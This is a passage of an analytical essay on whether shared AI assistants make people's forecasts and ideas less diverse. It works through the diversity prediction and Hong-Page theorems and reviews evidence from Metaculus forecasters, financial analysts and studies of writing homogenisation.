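Since 1 − k is the dissimilarity score, the score is half the squared distance. Averaging half the squared distance over all pairs gives the variance, as it does for ordinary numbers. With the estimates 70, 90, 110 and 150, the squared differences average 1,750 over all 16 ordered pairs, including each estimate paired with itself. Half of that is 875, the prediction diversity from the first section. Collective idea diversity is thus the variance of the texts in the feature space:

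D = (1/n)Σ|v_i − v̄|²

where v̄ is the average of the vectors. The proof of the theorem works for vectors as well as numbers, so for any target point t,

|v̄ − t|² = (1/n)Σ|v_i − t|² − D

The theorem relates collective error, average individual error and diversity. Its equation holds wherever we put the target, but we can't use the mathematics to determine which point represents "the right idea".

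The choice of target can determine which group looks better. Suppose ten people each propose a use for an empty shop, and two proposals have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they differ.

| Proposals | Target | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cafés | Café | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten different uses, one a café | Café | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten cafés | Library | 2 | 0 | 2 |
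| Ten different uses, none a library | Library | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The group with no diversity has no collective error if the target is a café, but the varied group has a much lower collective error if the target is a library, even though nobody in either group thought of a library. The varied group does better in the second case only because the average of ten different vectors is short, so it isn't very far from any target.

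One choice of target does have a clear meaning, which is the average of the unaided texts. The collective error of the assisted texts then measures how far the assistant has shifted the group as a whole, and it equals

2D_HC − D_H − D_C

With unaided diversity set to 1, the GPT-5.4 figures give a shift of about 0.67 and a diversity of 0.33 among the copied texts. These add up to 1, so a typical copied text is about as far from the centre of people's ideas as a typical person's text is. But two-thirds of that squared distance comes from the shift, which is the same for every copied text. Splitting the distance this way separates a change in what people write about from a loss of variety, but it doesn't show whether the new ideas are better.

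### Where ideas depart from the theorem

Creative tasks often have several good answers, and the equation can then fail. Suppose a new restaurant could succeed by charging either £10 or £90 a meal, but would fail at prices in between. Half of its advisers recommend £10 and half recommend £90. If we measure error as the squared distance to the nearest good price, every adviser has an error of zero. The average recommendation is £50, which has an error of 1,600, and the diversity is also 1,600. The theorem would give the average an error of 0 − 1,600, but a squared distance can't be negative. The guarantee that the average does at least as well as a typical adviser also fails, because the average is worse than every adviser.

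Ideas also have no meaningful average. In the feature space, every text's vector has a length of 1, but the average vector has a squared length of 1 − D. Unless all the texts are equivalent, the average therefore has a length below 1, and no possible text corresponds to it. The equation still holds, but its left-hand side is the error of this average.

People and AI systems can still blend several ideas into one, but a blend is a new text and may be worse than the originals. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026), teams of AI models answered 42 tasks. When a model blended a team's answers into one, a panel of AI judges did not prefer the blend to a single model's answer on any task. When judges instead picked the best answer from a team of different models, the chosen answer usually beat the single model's. The study tested only AI models, but it suggests that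 a group should often choose among its ideas instead of trying to average them.

Other differences between ideas and estimates don't change the equation, but they do change how we should interpret it. People who share a culture already have similar ideas before they consult an assistant. In the follow-up study, 20 unaided explanations contained only 7.5 distinct ideas. That similarity lowers D_H, so the loss due to the assistant should be measured from that level rather than from complete variety. An assistant might also suggest ideas that are unusual in a particular culture, which would raise D_HC and could make a partly assisted population more varied. The same assistant could increase diversity within each country while making different countries more alike. To detect this, researchers would have to compare texts between countries as well as within them.

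Reliance may also depend on skill. The quadratic formula treats adopters as a random sample of the population. If weaker writers adopt the assistant more often, the remaining unaided texts come mainly from stronger writers, and D_H for that group may differ from D_H for the whole population. The equation still holds for whatever texts the population produces, but a curve based on random mixing may not predict their diversity. The effect on quality could be larger. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the least creative writers gained most from AI. If only such writers used it, the average story would improve, and the most original writers would keep writing without it.

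The curve is least reliable when ideas influenced by AI feed into later ones. The formula assumes that non-users write as they would without the assistant, so D_H stays the same at every adoption rate. But non-users read what users publish. If they borrow from it, D_H will fall as adoption rises, and diversity will decline faster than the formula predicts. The equation still describes the population at any given moment, but not how one generation of ideas affects the next.

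*The Interaction Tax* (2026) shows that this kind of borrowing can quickly make AI agents' solutions more alike. When agents saw one another's full solutions, the average distance between their solutions fell by 27 per cent, from 0.315 to 0.229, and most of the convergence happened within a single round. People may converge more slowly, and building on earlier work can be useful. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared groups in which each person improved the previous person's solution with groups whose members worked separately and then picked the best solution. The better method depended on the problem's complexity and on an aspect of the individuals' skill.

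### Groups that pick their best idea

A company that collects proposals for a new product will usually develop only a few of them, so the quality of its best idea matters more than the average. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and the company can recognise the best one. The best of ten independent ideas will then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

An assistant may correlate the quality of a group's ideas, so that they tend to be good or bad together. If the correlation is ρ, each idea's quality is the sum of a part shared by the whole group, with variance ρ, and a part of its own, with variance 1 − ρ. The shared part raises or lowers every idea equally, so it can't make one stand out. The expected quality of the best idea is therefore √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent ideas, or about 0.71 times at a correlation of 0.5. The last column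 shows how much the assistant must raise average quality to make up for the loss, calculated before rounding.

| Number of ideas | Best idea, independent | Best idea, correlation of 0.5 | Increase in average quality needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.95 |

Larger groups need a bigger improvement because they lose more from having similar ideas. But similarity lowers the quality of the best idea less than it lowers the accuracy of an average. The best of 100 ideas with a correlation of 0.5 is about as good as the best of 16 independent ones. Averaging 100 estimates with the same correlation is only about as accurate as averaging 2 independent ones.

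The result here also depends on how alike people's ideas were before they used an assistant. If a shared culture had already given their ideas a correlation of 0.2, the best of ten unaided ideas would be 1.38 standard deviations above the mean. An assistant that raised the correlation to 0.5 would then have to improve average quality by only 0.29 standard deviations to make up for the lost variety.

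If the correlation in quality between people's ideas rose from 0 to 0.5, the smallest gain in creativity from the earlier brainstorming experiments with ChatGPT (0.32 standard deviations) would not offset the resulting loss for a group of ten, while the largest (1.88) would more than offset it even for a group of a thousand. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because those experiments measured how similar the ideas were in meaning, and ideas with similar meanings can differ in quality.

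Outright duplication is easier to assess. Twenty people who work alone might produce seven or eight distinct ideas, and 20 who copy an assistant might produce two, roughly as in the follow-up study. If all versions of an idea are equally good, the best idea is expected to be about 1.39 standard deviations above the mean in the first group and 0.56 in the second. The assistant would have to raise average quality by about 0.8 standard deviations to compensate.

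These calculations assume that someone can identify the best idea. Maryanskyy and colleagues define the quality of a selector, s, as the share of the gap between the average idea and the best one that the selector captures. A random choice has an s of 0 and a perfect choice has an s of 1. The expected quality of the chosen idea is

average + s × (best − average)

For ten ideas, an unaided group can expect 1.54s. If the assistant raises average quality by g and the correlation to 0.5, an assisted group can expect g + 1.09s. The unaided group does better only if s is greater than g / 0.45. If g is 0.3, its selector needs an s above about 0.67 for ten ideas and above 0.41 for a hundred. A company that is poor at judging ideas may therefore be better off with an assistant that produces reliably good but similar ones.

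The results of Maryanskyy and colleagues fit this pattern. When judges picked the best answer, the team of different models beat the single model about 81 per cent of the time, while a team of identical models did so 51 per cent of the time. When the different models took a majority vote instead, their advantage disappeared. The judges who scored the answers had also helped to choose them, which favours the teams whose answers were chosen by judges. Independent judges found effects in the same direction, but much smaller.

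### The Hong-Page theorem

The "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which Sourati and colleagues cite, comes from a 2004 paper by Hong and Page called *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. It concerns people who improve one another's solutions, so it seems better suited to creative work than the diversity prediction theorem, which is an equation about averages. However, it still requires that a best answer exist, even though it doesn't require averaging ideas.

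An example from Romaniega has four solutions, a to d, and three problem solvers. Each solver takes the current solution and either improves it or gets stuck.

| Solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a (stuck) | b |
| b | 0.50 | b (stuck) | c | b (stuck) |
| c | 0.75 | d | c (stuck) | c (stuck) |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

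Solver 1 does best alone, reaching an average value of 0.75 from a random starting point, compared with about 0.69 for each of the others. But if it starts at a or b, it gets stuck at b, and so does any number of copies of it. Solver 2 can move from b to c, and solver 1 can then move from c to d, so together they always find the best solution.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that everyone agrees on the value of each solution, that exactly one solution is best, and that nobody ever makes a solution worse. It also assumes that one solver is better than all the others, that no solver always finds the best solution, and that wherever one gets stuck, another can make an improvement. Under these assumptions, a large enough random group will almost certainly include all the types of solver it needs to always reach the best solution. The top performers from a much larger pool will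 all be copies of the best solver, so they will get stuck where it does. Hong and Page say that the top performers are identical only because this version has a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version they are only similar.

The main objection comes from the mathematician Abigail Thompson, who argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated and, once corrected, adds little to its assumptions. It is false because two solutions might have the same value. One solver could then move from the first to the second and another could move back, so somebody can always make a change without anyone improving the solution. Requiring all values to differ fixes this. But the assumptions then already imply that the whole set of solvers always succeeds and that copies of the best solver sometimes fail, so the conclusion follows almost immediately.

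Thompson also objects to how Page applied the theorem to hiring. With six types of solver, the proof might compare 50 solvers drawn at random with the best 50 from a pool of 10,000, where everyone in the pool is a copy of one of the six. An employer chooses among applicants who are all different, and ten good applicants can divide up the work in a way that ten copies of an algorithm can't. Romaniega adds that the random group normally includes the best solver, so the theorem compares the best solver alone with the best solver plus helpers. He also shows that changing the assumptions slightly, so that solvers can undo one another's work, leads to the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity.

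The objection shows that Hong and Page's theorem isn't evidence about real teams. Like the diversity prediction theorem, it can't show that a team will improve if it becomes more diverse. But Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, which don't depend on the proof. Their solvers searched for high values on a ring of 2,000 points with random values up to 100. Each solver could look ahead by three fixed distances between 1 and 12, and moved whenever it found a higher value. Over 50 trials, groups of the ten best solvers reached an average of 92.56, and groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached 94.53.

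Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reproduced this result with groups of nine. The random group won 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. They then made neighbouring points more alike, so that a good solution was more likely to have other good solutions nearby. Once the values were smooth enough, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. They explain that when values are completely random, the best solvers on one problem are merely lucky and have no advantage on the next. On smoother problems, their ability carries over, and they are more like real experts. Random groups regained the lead when solvers could choose from a wider range of distances. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but finds that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show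 when.

For people who share an assistant, the most useful lesson from these simulations is that a group benefits when its members have methods the others lack. Hong and Page instead measured diversity by how often two solvers had different distances in the same position, so they counted a solver that tries 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one that tries 9, 5 and 6, even though both try the same three distances. Thompson found that groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure did worse than the typical random group, and concluded that the random groups succeeded because of randomness. Grim and colleagues disagreed, because groups chosen to cover as many different distances as possible did better than random ones.

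How much finished texts differ may not show whether the people in a group use different methods. Two people who follow the same assistant's approach to a problem could write very different proposals and still overlook the same solution. Two others could reach the same proposal by different methods. Their texts would show no diversity, even though one of them might solve the next problem where the other gets stuck.

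## Evidence from AI use outside the laboratory

People's methods are even harder to observe in everyday work than in an experiment. Researchers usually have only the forecasts and texts that people produced, and often don't know who consulted an assistant. They can use these forecasts and texts to measure whether diversity has fallen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To measure whether groups have become less accurate, they also need true outcomes to compare with the groups' answers.

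On both questions, comparing the years before and after the release can mislead, because forecasting becomes easier or harder for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the four people who estimated 70, 90, 110 and 150 when the truth was 100 have a calmer following year, and everyone's distance from the truth halves. The last row of the table shows what would have happened in the first year if everyone had moved halfway towards an assistant's answer of 80.

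| | Average individual error | Prediction diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, no assistant | 900 | 875 | 25 |
| Calmer year, no assistant | 225 | 218.75 | 6.25 |
| First year, with assistant | 275 | 218.75 | 56.25 |

Prediction diversity falls to the same value in both cases, so researchers who measure only diversity can't tell whether a calm year or a shared assistant caused the fall. Collective error differs between the two cases, but it also depends on how hard the year was to predict. To attribute a change to AI, researchers need to compare people who used it with people who faced the same conditions without it.

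### Forecasters on Metaculus

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro looked for signs of AI influence on Metaculus, where members estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known between 2019 and 2025, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

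The three models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. The models may have learned some of the outcomes during training, but the correlation was almost the same (0.78) without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly and very confidently. Spiro puts the effective size of the three models at about 1.3, but the standard formula for effective crowd size gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. At this correlation, the formula approaches 1.3 only as the number of models grows without limit.

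A forecaster would therefore gain little by averaging these models, but the correlation is weaker evidence that they share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people independently picked random probabilities between 0 and 1, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each person's random choices would add only about 0.083, which gives 0.25/0.333. For comparison, Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but it comes from a 2014 article, which can't have used these questions. A fair comparison would need the error correlations of individual Metaculus members on the same events.

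To test whether the models had influenced the crowd, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. He compared the last community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The predictions tended to move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But news about an event should move both people and models towards the eventual outcome, so Spiro allowed for that movement. He then estimated that the crowd had moved only 2.3 per cent of the distance towards the models (β = 0.023), which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

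This share corresponds to xw, the adoption rate times the reliance weight, in the earlier model of a shared assistant, but only roughly, because Metaculus uses a median instead of a mean. The estimate's confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the result is compatible with both no influence and a modest amount. The upper end is about what the model would give if one member in seven moved halfway to the models' answer.

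The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated. He suggests that about 500 questions would raise that chance to 80 per cent. The published standard error implies that it would take about 1,300, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions.

The timing is a more serious limitation. The second prediction could date from as early as two months after ChatGPT's release, when members had access to an earlier, weaker model than the three Spiro tested. If that model gave different answers, the test could fail to detect its influence. The test also can't measure how much forecasters rely on the assistants they have now.

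Spiro found no fall in variance either (p = 0.94), but he measured the variance of the community's predictions across different questions. A fall would have meant that the crowd was giving more similar probabilities to different events. The community prediction doesn't show how much members disagreed about the same event, so prediction diversity could have fallen sharply without changing the result.

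The study also doesn't show whether the crowd became more or less accurate after ChatGPT's release. Over the whole period, the community's Brier score was 0.084, far better than the models' scores of 0.161 to 0.183. Spiro points out that such skilled forecasters may be least likely to defer to a model.

Another part of the study suggests that people and models made similar errors before ChatGPT existed. Spiro calculated how far forecasts exceeded outcomes, on average, in five subject areas. The table gives these biases in percentage points, so +25 means the forecast probabilities were 25 points too high.

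| Subject | People before ChatGPT | Models | People after ChatGPT | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25.0 | +24.9 | −8.1 | 16 | 8 |
| Society | +13.3 | +16.7 | +2.7 | 31 | 15 |
| Health | −1.6 | +12.1 | +16.8 | 34 | 6 |
| Economics | +0.1 | +7.9 | +1.7 | 20 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +6.8 | +7.4 | −6.5 | 90 | 19 |

Across the five subjects, the correlation between the models' biases and people's was 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models inherited people's biases from their training text. If so, an assistant would tend to repeat errors that a crowd already shares. In the earlier model, a crowd with correlated errors became less accurate after consulting an assistant that shared those errors.

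But five subjects are very few for a correlation, and this correlation depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions. Without technology, it falls to about 0.55. The shared outcomes are also a problem here, because if few of the technology events happened, anybody who gave them moderate probabilities would appear too optimistic. Spiro suggests that the later reversal could mean technology enthusiasts had learned to correct for the models' overconfidence, but the reversal is based on eight questions, and a permutation test found no significant change in the correlation (p = 0.92).

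### Analysts who use the same data

Financial analysts' forecasts allow a more direct test. Several analysts usually forecast the same company's earnings, and the company later reports the true figure. Investors often use the average or median forecast, called the consensus. From the individual forecasts and the reported figure, researchers could calculate all three terms of the theorem for each company and year.

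Before ChatGPT, financial analysts shared sources of information such as the data services Bloomberg and FactSet. In *Financial Data Providers and the Diversity of Market Opinions*, Coleman and Dyer (2024) studied 595,642 reports that 3,596 analysts wrote between 2008 and 2017. They inferred each brokerage's subscriptions from the sources named in the reports, then compared pairs of analysts who forecast the same company's earnings for the same year.

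Analysts with more similar data services made more similar forecasts. An increase of one standard deviation in the similarity of their services was associated with a 14.67 per cent increase in the similarity of their forecasts. They also tended to publish at more similar times and to make similarly bold forecasts. Many practitioners had told Coleman and Dyer that they expected no such effect, because the services mostly repackage the same company filings. Shared data could also have made forecasts more diverse, if analysts who knew their rivals had the same data had tried harder to stand out.

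The effect was larger for paid services than for public sources. It was weaker among highly rated analysts, who are more likely to learn things from company managers that they couldn't get from a data service. It was also weaker among analysts whose brokerages had many subscriptions.

Brokerages with similar data subscriptions may be alike in other ways, so Coleman and Dyer also followed pairs of brokerages as their subscriptions changed and analysts as they changed employers. Forecasts still became more alike when data sources did. Fixed similarities between brokerages are therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a brokerage might change its subscriptions and its methods at the same time.

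They also found that the consensus tended to be more accurate when the forecasts behind it drew on more varied data services. This evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on diversity because it is a correlation, and companies whose analysts use varied sources may be easier to forecast for some other reason. The study predates ChatGPT, so it can only suggest what a shared assistant might do. An assistant supplies interpretations as well as data, so its effect on diversity could be larger.

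A field experiment provides stronger evidence on accuracy. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Zhi Da and Xing Huang (2020) studied Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from the public. The more information users viewed on the site before forecasting, the less weight they gave to their own information. This made their individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. With squared error, the theorem implies that this can happen only if prediction diversity falls by more than average individual error does.

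People who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide others' forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when people forecast without seeing them, and the random selection rules out a general change over time as the explanation. In November 2015 the site began to hide others' forecasts until users had submitted their own. But the hidden forecasts came from the crowd itself, whereas an assistant may add information that nobody in the crowd has, which could offset some of the harm.

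### When a data service added AI

In December 2023, FactSet gave its subscribers an AI assistant called Mercury, which answers questions about financial data and draws charts. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) uses Mercury's introduction to study how AI affects analysts' reports. The September 2026 version covers 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024. It compares the change in reports that cited FactSet with the change in reports that didn't, so events that affected all analysts equally should cancel out.

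Reports that cited FactSet after the launch used 26 per cent more sources, covered 24 per cent more topics and applied 21 per cent more analytical methods. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But the accuracy of their earnings forecasts, relative to other analysts' recent forecasts for the same company, fell by 0.157 standard deviations.

Accuracy fell mainly among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. To test whether the information had become worse, Xue and colleagues gave a machine-learning model the contents of the reports, company data and recent forecasts. The model's forecasts showed no similar loss of accuracy. Xue and colleagues conclude that the assistant gave busy analysts more information than they could check and combine. However, the model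 may have had an unfair advantage because its training data included later years.

Xue and colleagues measured the accuracy of individual analysts and did not test whether their forecasts became more alike. Because the measure is relative, it also can't show whether the consensus became worse. If every analyst's error doubled, their relative accuracy would stay the same. If the busy analysts' extra errors were independent, prediction diversity would have risen almost as much as average individual error, and the consensus of a large group would have changed little. The consensus would have become less accurate if the assistant led many analysts to make the same mistake.

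The comparison also can't fully separate the effect of Mercury from other changes among FactSet's users. Xue and colleagues knew which reports cited FactSet, but not whether the analysts had used Mercury. The share of reports that cited FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the group included new users after the launch. Some analysts in the comparison group may have used ChatGPT or other AI tools. Xue and colleagues found no similar changes in reports that cited rival data services, so an improvement common to all services is a less likely explanation.

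Xue and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research by Bertomeu and colleagues on Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, which suggested that AI improves analysts' accuracy. They think that a general chatbot may save analysts time on routine tasks, while Mercury gives them more material to read. A sudden ban makes it easier to separate AI's effect from slow trends, but a month is too short to show whether analysts' ideas gradually converge.

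AI might even reduce herding, in which investors copy one another's trades, and so remove one source of similarity in financial markets. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, had language models act as traders in classic herding experiments. The models relied more on their private information than people had, and followed the market less. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But when they told the models to maximise profit, the models followed others when that was rational.

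These were simulations, so they don't show that herding has fallen in real markets. The simulated traders also received different private information, whereas investors who ask the same assistant about the same company may receive much the same analysis. Those investors could then make the same mistake even if they ignored one another's trades.

### Changes in how people write

Evidence on writing covers far more people but addresses only diversity, not accuracy. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. Zhivar Sourati also led the opinion article described in the first section.

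The best-known result in Sourati and colleagues' paper, a fall of 21 to 50 per cent in the variance of writing complexity, comes from an experiment and doesn't measure a change in the world's writing. They took 1,000 computer-science abstracts from the arXiv preprint server and 1,000 stories from Reddit, all from before ChatGPT, and had three language models rephrase them or correct their grammar. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source that they highlight, the rewritten texts varied significantly less in complexity. In one of the other two, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by 23 per cent.

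The models rewrote every text, an adoption rate of 1. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI writing habits, cites an estimate by Kobak and colleagues that language models had processed at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts in 2024. If a model rewrote that share of a set of texts and left their average complexity unchanged, a 21 to 50 per cent fall in the variance of complexity among the rewritten texts would reduce the variance of the whole set by only about 3 to 7 per cent.

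Sourati and colleagues also measured how much writing complexity varied each month in three collections of real texts. Two run from January 2018 to November 2024, and the third, articles from the American local news network Patch, ends a year earlier.

| Texts | Number | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Later trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science abstracts | 80,238 | Falling | None detected | Fell faster |
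| Patch news articles | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Large fall | Falling |
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | None detected | None detected | Falling |

All three trends turned downwards or became steeper after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if AI were making writing more uniform. But the details make it harder to identify AI as the cause. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before the release, so something else must have started that trend. The variance of the Patch articles fell sharply at the release, when few journalists can have been using ChatGPT. A change in the site's editors, contributors or format could also have caused that drop.

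To link the changes more closely to AI, Sourati and colleagues used a program called Binoculars to estimate what share of each month's texts AI had written. They then used a Granger causality test to check whether this share helped to predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for the Patch articles.

Such a test can't rule out a third factor that affects both series, such as a change in who posts on a site. It is also fragile here. For the Reddit stories, it used values from each of the previous 20 months, but the data covered only 83 months, most of them before ChatGPT. In those earlier months, the program must have been wrong about many of the texts it attributed to AI. Wu and colleagues, who redrew the three series, also warn that timing alone doesn't isolate a causal effect.

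### Similar style and similar ideas

Writing complexity is a poor measure of how diverse a group's ideas are. Two proposals for an empty shop can have equally long sentences and equally difficult words even if one is for a café and the other for a library, and ten people can describe the same café in ten different styles. In the rewriting experiments, Sourati and colleagues used embeddings to compare each original with its new version, and 87 per cent of the similarity scores were above 0.95. The models seem to have changed the style much more than the meaning.

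Those scores may miss small but important changes. Wu and colleagues describe an August 2026 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues in which AI editing changed the intended meaning of texts, even when the AI was asked only to improve the grammar. If such changes tend to be similar across texts, ideas could become more alike even though each text stays close to its original.

AI rewriting can also shift a group's writing as a whole. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' personal traits from their texts. After a language model rewrote the texts, the programs were less accurate, and many of their new errors were in the same direction. For example, they more often misclassified writers as older and Republicans as Democrats. According to Nature Asia (2026), AI-assisted writing could make language-based assessments less reliable in recruitment and mental healthcare. This would matter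 even if people's ideas remained as varied as before.

In *Creative link between words and ideas*, Angela Duckworth, Adam Green and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 university applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release and some after. The later statements had a more varied vocabulary but less varied ideas, both within each essay and between applicants. The applicants were applying to four American universities, according to an earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*.

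The comparison over time can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in American admissions over the same period. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but allowed universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives, which may have influenced applicants' choice of topics. Duckworth, Green and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas. These experiments make AI a plausible cause of at least part of the change, but they don't show how large that part is.

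Scientific papers may have become more alike in content too. *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of more than 400,000 papers in the Web of Science database. After ChatGPT's release, authors each published more papers, and the papers became more similar in content and style.

This could mean that scientists are taking the same ideas from AI, but there are other explanations. Many researchers began to study language models after 2022, which would make papers more alike even if they were written without AI. Authors who publish more may also write several papers on one topic. A stronger test would compare similar papers by authors who did and didn't use AI, within the same field and year. To find out whether science had become less accurate, researchers would also need to check the papers' conclusions against later results.

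People may also react against the similarity they notice. Liu reports that more and more writers deliberately avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI. If they keep an assistant's ideas and change only its wording, measures of style will make their work look more independent than it is.
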